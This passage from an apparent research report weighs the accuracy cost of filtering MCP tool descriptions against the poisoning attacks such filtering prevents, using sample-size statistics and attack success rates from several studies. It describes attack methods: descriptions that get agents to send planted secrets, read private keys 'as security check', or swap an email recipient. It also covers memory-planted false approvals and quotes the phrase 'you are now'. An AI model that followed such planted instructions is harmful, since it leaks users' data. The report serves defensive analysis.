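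An agent can succeed on a task once and fail on it the next time with the same text. The simplest way to measure this variation is to run every task twice with the original text. If 10% of outcomes differ between those two runs and 14% differ between the original and the truncated text, most of the changes in the main comparison are random. The tester can reduce their effect by running every task several times and averaging the results.

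Running each task five times in each arm cuts the random part of the variance from 0.10 to 0.02. The other 0.04 stays, so the formula uses 0.06 instead of 0.14, and a 2-point margin needs about 1,180 tasks instead of 2,740. But the two arms together then take about 11,800 runs, compared with about 5,500 when the agent attempts each task once per arm. Repeating runs is therefore worthwhile only when good tasks are hard to write.

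The repeats are best run in the same week as the rest of the experiment, with the arms interleaved, because a provider can change a hosted model without notice. Hasan and colleagues took the baseline for three of their four models from an earlier paper, so they lost the protection of pairing for those models. It is also easy to read too much into a small number of runs. Han ran each combination of agent, model and condition 20 times, without first calculating what size of effect 20 runs could detect. Even if all 20 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%.

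Averages over models can be badly misleading. In Han's experiment with the harmless tool, the security label cut the overall call rate from 92.8% to 51.7%, but the rate fell from 80% to 20% with one model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and only from 98.3% to 91.7% with another (MiniMax-M3). The agent program mattered about as much. The rate fell from 100% to 81.7% in Claude Code and from 98.3% to 45% in Hermes.

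The tester should report each model separately and include the model that will be deployed, running in the agent software it will be deployed with. If a company wants to claim that a defence is acceptable on all three of its models, each model must pass the non-inferiority test. The company doesn't have to correct for multiple tests, because each added model makes the claim harder to establish. If each model has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all three will pass only about half the time.

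Running five arms on three models for 231 tasks would cost between about $1,100 and $9,000 at Hasan and colleagues' estimated price per run of MCP-Universe. The original and restricted arms need the full number of tasks, but the other three help diagnose the result and can run on a sample. A large set of single-call tests, which are much cheaper, can also identify the restrictions that do obvious damage before researchers pay for whole tasks.

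### Tasks that share a tool

The calculations so far treat every task as a separate piece of evidence. If a length cap removes the date format from `reschedule_delivery`, however, every request that uses the tool may fail in the same way, and ten such requests are hardly more informative than one. Statisticians call this *clustering*. When each tool has *k* tasks, it inflates the variance by a factor of about

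1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where *ρ* is the correlation between the changes in outcome for two tasks that use the same tool.

Suppose the parcel company's 500 tasks cover 50 tools, with ten tasks each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 2.8, so the 500 tasks give about as much information as 180 independent ones. The interval for the loss becomes −1.5 to 9.5 points instead of 0.7 to 7.3, and the company can no longer be confident that truncating does any harm, or that any harm is small.

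Adding tools helps more than adding tasks per tool. To reach the equivalent of 440 independent tasks, the company would need about 1,230 tasks with ten per tool, but only about 530 with two per tool, spread over 265 tools. The TRUSTDESC study used 208 tasks, four for each of 52 tools. With the same ρ, these would be equivalent to 130 independent tasks, and the study could rule out only losses above about 9 points.

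Nobody knows ρ in advance, and the usual method avoids it. The tester draws a new sample of tools at random with replacement, includes every task for each tool drawn, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This method, called a *cluster bootstrap*, also keeps the two arms of each task together. Clustered intervals aren't always wider than naive ones, which treat all the trials as unrelated. In *SINGED* (2026), a study of agents that pick software packages, the agents ran a counterfeit in 36 of 162 trials under one procedure and in 26 of 162 under another. The clustered interval for the 6.2-point difference runs from −0.6 to 13.0. The naive interval would run from −2.4 to 14.7, probably wider because it ignores the matching between the two procedures.

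Tools on the same server usually share an author and a writing style, so drawing whole servers is safer when there are enough of them. With few clusters, the method becomes unreliable, and adding tasks does not fix this. Hou and Yang, for example, had nine instruction texts, too few for even a 19-point difference to be significant.

### Results for each tool

An average loss of 4 points could mean that every tool got slightly worse or that four tools in fifty became nearly useless. The company would drop the cap in the first case and exempt or rewrite a few descriptions in the second. A test report should therefore list the loss for each tool, weighted by how often people use it if known, and show how the losses are distributed.

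Ten tasks per tool are too few to judge an individual tool. If 14% of outcomes change at random and the cap does no harm, about one tool in fifty will still show a net loss of at least three tasks. The same problem affects counts of regressions, such as the 16.67% of cases in which Hasan and colleagues found worse performance. In most of those cases, the difference was a single task.

The better procedure has two stages. The tester uses the main experiment to pick the tools with the largest losses, then writes perhaps 50 new tasks for each and runs both arms again. The old tasks can't count towards the second result, because the tester chose these tools for their poor results on them. The first-stage logs can help identify real problems, since a tool whose failed calls all contain the same error, such as a reversed day and month, is much more likely to have one than a tool with three unrelated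 failures.

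## Weighing the accuracy cost against the attacks prevented

Whether a 4-point accuracy loss is worth accepting depends on how many attacks the restriction stops and how much damage they would have done. Researchers have measured fairly well how often poisoned metadata works on a given model, but nobody has good figures for how often an agent encounters it in ordinary use.

### How often poisoned metadata works

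The largest recent measurement is Shaikh and Montaruli's, from 22–24 July 2026. They gave each agent a harmless request and connected it to two MCP servers. One had ordinary tools for handling files and sending web requests. The other belonged to the attacker, and in most scenarios its text was written to make the model send a planted secret to an address the researchers controlled. They tested 45 scenarios on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks. About 500 combinations crashed or weren't supported by the framework. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the other 9,215 runs, or 22.9%.

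In 255 of these successes the secret reached the researchers' server, and in another 487 the server received a request without it. The other 1,371 ended with the model's call. In most of those, the model had called one of the attacker's own tools, which the researchers had built only to record the call. A real attacker's tool would have done more, so the share of runs with a confirmed theft (2.8%) understates the danger. The 22.9% success rate probably overstates it a little, because in 290 of the successes the model only read the planted file.

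The attack success rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 runs) to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Newer Claude models had lower rates than older ones, with Opus 4.8 at 1.5% and Sonnet 4.5 at 14.5%. Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, at 43.7% against 21.6%, so upgrading doesn't always help. In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, so testers have to check whether a model made the call, even when it flagged the injection.

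Frameworks mattered much less on average. Nine of the 12 had average attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the 12 inspects tool descriptions. But for a single model, attack success varied across those nine frameworks by a median of 10 points, and by 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its executor rarely completes the outgoing call that a poisoned description is meant to trigger, and it might well fail to complete legitimate outgoing calls too. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* covers seven finished client applications and attributes their security mainly to their trust models and validation. Both findings can hold, since an application can add checks that its framework lacks.

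Attacks succeeded more often in an earlier study, *MCPTox* (2025), which added poisoned tools to 45 real MCP servers and tested 20 model settings. The success rate averaged 36.5% and reached 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable. For example, turning on reasoning raised the rate for Qwen3-8B from 14.0% to 41.8%. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

Attacks fooled DeepSeek-R1 in 70.9% of cases in *MCPTox* and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. The two studies used different attacks and different tests. In *MCPTox*, the model only had to write the attacker's call, while in Shaikh and Montaruli's runs it had to work through a framework that ran its calls. A model that uses tools badly would look resistant in the second test, so a baseline of harmless tasks is needed to tell resistance from incompetence.

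### How many poisoned tools are in circulation

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 of its 21,643 servers for overt tool poisoning, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files. The scan found none. With no hits in *n* servers, the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of servers the scanner would flag is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), or 0.027% here.

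That bound is probably too low. The scanner checks tool descriptions that it extracts from source code, and it found any in only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. If it had nothing to check in the others, *n* is closer to 4,238 and the bound rises to 0.09%. Kraishan also notes that the scanner misses obfuscated instructions. Its patterns don't cover implicit tool poisoning either.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers in July and put 47 (11.4%) in the tool-poisoning category. That test was much looser. It searched descriptions for known injection phrases such as "you are now" and flagged servers whose tools changed during a session without notice. A harmless server could fail the second check by offering more tools once a user has connected an account.

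*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six cases among the suspicious descriptions in one marketplace, mcp.so. The example it prints tells the model to call a tool named `mark_email_as_handled` after finishing its task, which could be an attack or just part of the author's intended workflow. Scanner alerts are poor evidence unless someone reads them. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a check of existing MCP scanners in which fewer than half of the sampled alerts proved correct.

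A defender needs to know the share of tasks in which the agent reads poisoned metadata, and none of these counts measures that. One poisoned server with many users can expose more tasks than a hundred that nobody installs, and an attacker can send a link to one chosen company without listing the server anywhere. As a rough conversion, if an agent connects to five servers picked at random from the registry, a bound of 0.027% per server means that at most 1 task in 740 is exposed to overt poisoning, or 1 in 220 with the 0.09% bound.

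### The break-even rule

Suppose a restriction has an accuracy cost *C*, measured here as the share of tasks it spoils, and a completed task is worth *V*. The restriction then costs C × V per task on average. Let *p* be the share of tasks exposed to poisoned metadata, *S* the fall in attack success rate that the restriction brings about, and *H* the average harm of a successful attack. The harm prevented per task is p × S × H, so the restriction pays for itself when

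p × S × H > C × V

The break-even exposure is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (C × V) / (S × H)

In an invented example, a restriction spoils 4% of the parcel company's tasks, as truncation did in the earlier example, and halves attack success on every model. A completed task is worth $1, and a successful attack costs $2,000. For Amazon Nova Pro, *S* is half of 49.7%, or 0.2485. Over 12,400 tasks, the restriction spoils 496 tasks worth $496. If one of the 12,400 is exposed to poisoned metadata, the restriction prevents an expected loss of about $497 (0.2485 × $2,000). The break-even exposure is therefore about 1 task in 12,400.

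| Model | Attack success rate | Break-even exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% | 1 in 12,400 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% | 1 in 10,900 |
| All 18 models together | 22.9% | 1 in 5,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | 1 in 3,600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1 in 380 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1 in 100 |

The last row depends on two successful attacks. The 95% interval for 2 in 465 is about 0.1% to 1.5%, so the break-even exposure for Claude Fable 5 could be anywhere from 1 in 30 to 1 in 390. The parcel company's accuracy loss is also uncertain, with an interval of 0.7 to 7.3 points, and every figure in the table varies by a factor of ten across that range.

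For Claude Fable 5, the break-even exposure of 1 in 100 in the table is higher than even the looser bound of 1 in 220 from the registry scan, so overt poisoning in randomly chosen registry servers is probably too rare to justify this restriction. The scan is too small to show whether the restriction is justified for Nova Pro. Its break-even exposure is 1 task in 12,400, which an agent with five servers reaches if about 1 server in 62,000 is poisoned. A scanner would have to find roughly 240,000 clean servers to rule that out, and the registry has only 21,643. One poisoned server among them, installed as often as any other, would be enough to justify the restriction.

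### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats *S* as fixed, but attackers respond to defences. The attacks in *MCPTox* and in Shaikh and Montaruli's study came from published patterns, and nobody had tuned them against a particular filter. Even so, Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner missed some attacks written in languages other than English, and one kind of attack, a fake compliance rule in Chinese or German, succeeded in 66.0% of runs. Attackers who switch to whatever the filter misses may succeed just as often.

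If attackers adapt until the restriction lowers Nova Pro's attack success by only 5 points instead of 25, the break-even exposure rises from 1 in 12,400 to 1 in 2,500. Tests against adaptive attackers are rare, and the one for TRUSTDESC was too small to be conclusive. Attackers can also combine channels. Han found that a security label cut the share of runs in which an agent went along with a malicious tool from 90.6% to 9.4%, but the share rose to 61.7% when the attacker had also planted a false record of past approval in the agent's memory.

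Exposure to attacks can also change. If many companies filter text from unknown servers, attackers have more reason to take over or buy servers that people already trust.

Rare catastrophes cause a different problem, because a few incidents can dominate the average, *H*. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $100 each and the other costs $1.9 million, for an average of about $2,000. A company that reviews 100 past incidents has a 90% chance of seeing only $100 losses. It would then put Nova Pro's break-even exposure at 1 in 620 instead of 1 in 12,400, and would wrongly decline the restriction at any exposure between the two. The rule also assumes that the company cares only about the average loss, which isn't true of a firm that a single $1.9 million loss would bankrupt.

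*C* is also an average. In an earlier invented example, a filter lowered accuracy by 40 points on the 10 tools in 100 that carried usage guidance and by nothing on the other 90, for an average loss of 4 points. A company could avoid the entire loss by exempting those 10 tools. If an attacker is equally likely to have poisoned any of the 100, the company gives up only about a tenth of the protection, and it can make up for that by having someone read the ten descriptions. This is probably the easiest improvement available to most defenders, but it requires results for each tool.

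### When the text itself prevents attacks

Cutting third-party text can also make an agent less secure. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, from July 2026, studies non-malicious servers with faulty code. One has a tool described only as "Convert a webpage to markdown". An attacker who can influence the user's request gets the model to pass the tool an address inside the server's private network, and the tool fetches the page. In 43 of the 53 reported vulnerabilities the researchers collected, untrusted input similarly reached a sensitive operation. On average, a repair changed about 204 lines of code and took maintainers 37 days.

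SpellSmith, the researchers' alternative, leaves the code alone and adds a warning to the tool's description. The warning names the sensitive operation, the parameters an attacker might control, the likely kind of flaw and the requests the model should refuse. SpellSmith also makes the model reconsider each call before the client runs it. The researchers tested both parts on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts.

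| Text added to the description | Attack success | Attack success when the model also reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

A warning about the wrong flaw worked nearly as well as one about the right flaw. This suggests that much of the effect comes from making the model less likely to call the tool at all, in which case it may also refuse harmless requests. Han's security label, for instance, nearly halved calls to a harmless tool. The SpellSmith results cover only attacks, so the accuracy cost of the warnings is unknown. Having the model reconsider each call produced most of the reduction in attacks, even without any change to the text.

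A sanitizer that deletes warnings and prohibitions, as the one in *VIGIL* does, would remove this protection wherever an honest author had written it. That's uncommon, since only 130 of the 1,856 tools in the same study (7%) have descriptions with security guidance. For those tools, the rule needs another term:

p × S × H > C × V + q × R × H′

Here *q* is the share of tasks in which someone tries to exploit a flaw in an honest tool, *R* is the rise in attack success when the warning is removed, and *H′* is the harm of such an attack. Based on the table, *R* could be as high as 0.5 for a good warning. At that value, if the restriction lowers the success of poisoning by 0.25 and both kinds of attack do equal harm, the restriction makes the agent less secure overall when attempts to exploit honest tools are more than half as common as poisoned metadata.

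### Enriching the text, cutting it or limiting actions

SpellSmith and the gains in task success that Hasan and colleagues measured are evidence for enriching descriptions. The main objection is that SpellSmith assumes an honest server. A dishonest author can also write rich descriptions, and an effective attack looks a lot like useful guidance. According to *MCPTox*, an effective poisoned description has a condition, an action and a plausible reason, such as a rule that the model must read a private key before any file operation "as security check". In the paper's tests, attack text designed for tool results, which lacked a condition or a reason, almost never worked when moved into descriptions.

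A defender can answer this objection by controlling who writes the text. TRUSTDESC does this where the tool's code is available. SpellSmith starts from the tool author's description, so it could carry an attacker's claims into the new text.

The case for *cutting* third-party text is that nothing else in the agent software inspects it. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about this and related weaknesses to four organizations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". The maintainers of the MCP software kit pointed to "host-side review of tool calls", which leaves the checking to the application. Microsoft and deepset, the company that develops the Haystack framework, replied that they treat MCP servers as trusted. That is reasonable for a company connecting to its own servers, but not for someone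 who has installed a stranger's.

The objection to cutting text from tool descriptions is that it lowers accuracy, and this harms honest authors rather than attackers. Attackers can reword their instructions to get past a filter that honest authors don't know exists. Most of the false alarms from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner came from text that helpfully pointed to another tool.

The third position is to leave the descriptions alone and limit the agent's actions. Shi and colleagues argue that scanning descriptions will always be incomplete because text can steer a model without naming another tool. They add that many references between tools are legitimate, such as a rule to verify a user's identity before a transfer. Han describes security labels as a "soft gate" that can't replace permissions, sandboxing or human review.

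Limiting actions mostly lowers *H* in the rule. If the parcel company lets its agent issue refunds only to the card that paid, and this cuts the average harm from $2,000 to $200, the break-even exposure for restricting text rises tenfold, to about 1 in 1,240 for Nova Pro. A company that limits actions first may no longer need to restrict the text.

Limits can fail too. The most successful kind of attack in *MCPTox*, with an average success rate of 46.7%, changes one value in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. A rule that only controls which tools the agent may use would not stop this attack. In some systems, a model writes the limits after reading the tool descriptions, and Shi and colleagues showed that an attacker can target that step with poisoned text. When they tested two such systems this way, attack success remained relatively high. Asking the user to approve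 each call helps, but the user doesn't see the sentence in a description that prompted the call. Limits also block some legitimate work, so they need the same accuracy test as any other defence.

### Different policies for different sources and models

Exposure to attacks depends mainly on where a tool comes from, while attack success depends mainly on the model. The table compares the same restriction across four sources of tools, and each cell shows the harm prevented per 100,000 tasks. The restriction, its cost of $4,000 per 100,000 tasks in lost accuracy, and the exposures are all invented.

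| Source of the tools | Exposed tasks | Amazon Nova Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 | $12 | $0.40 |
| A known vendor | 1 in 50,000 | $990 | $250 | $8 |
| Public registry | 1 in 5,000 | $9,900 | $2,500 | $80 |
| Unknown server from a link | 1 in 500 | $99,000 | $25,000 | $800 |

With Nova Pro, the restriction is worth the lost accuracy for registry tools and unknown servers. With GPT-5.5, it is worth it only for unknown servers, and with Claude Fable 5 it is never worth it. With all three models, the restriction isn't worth applying to the company's own tools, where it would probably reduce accuracy the most because their descriptions are probably the best. Applying the same filter to every tool would therefore be wrong for at least part of most deployments.

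The figures in the last column depend on how much damage the agent can do. At $200,000 per successful attack, those for Claude Fable 5 become $8,000 for registry tools and $80,000 for unknown servers, and the restriction is worth its cost in both cases. A model's resistance to attacks is therefore not enough reason to leave text unfiltered when the agent can move large sums.

Changing the model can also be better than restricting the text. For registry tools, moving from Nova Pro to Claude Fable 5 would prevent about 20 cents of expected harm per task, twice what the restriction prevents. If both models do the work equally well, it would be worth paying up to about 20 cents more per task for the change. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend treating the choice of model as a security decision, but caution that their scenarios follow published techniques. Some models may have been trained on those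 techniques and could do worse against a new attack.

Sorting tools by source requires a way to judge sources, and popularity is a poor one. Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security weaknesses in its code. Servers that had silently changed what they advertise had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. The scan found no poisoning, so neither result concerns it, but silent changes are at least a warning sign that is easy to check.

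A source can also change after someone has approved it. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name, most of them surely for ordinary reasons. The registry keeps no record of tool descriptions, so it can't be used to check whether those changed. An application can detect such changes by storing a fingerprint of each tool's metadata at approval, and ask for a new review when the fingerprint no longer matches. None of the 12 frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this. The check doesn't reduce accuracy while the text stays the same. After a legitimate update, however, an agent that keeps using the old description may call parameters that no longer exist, so a slow review can reduce accuracy.
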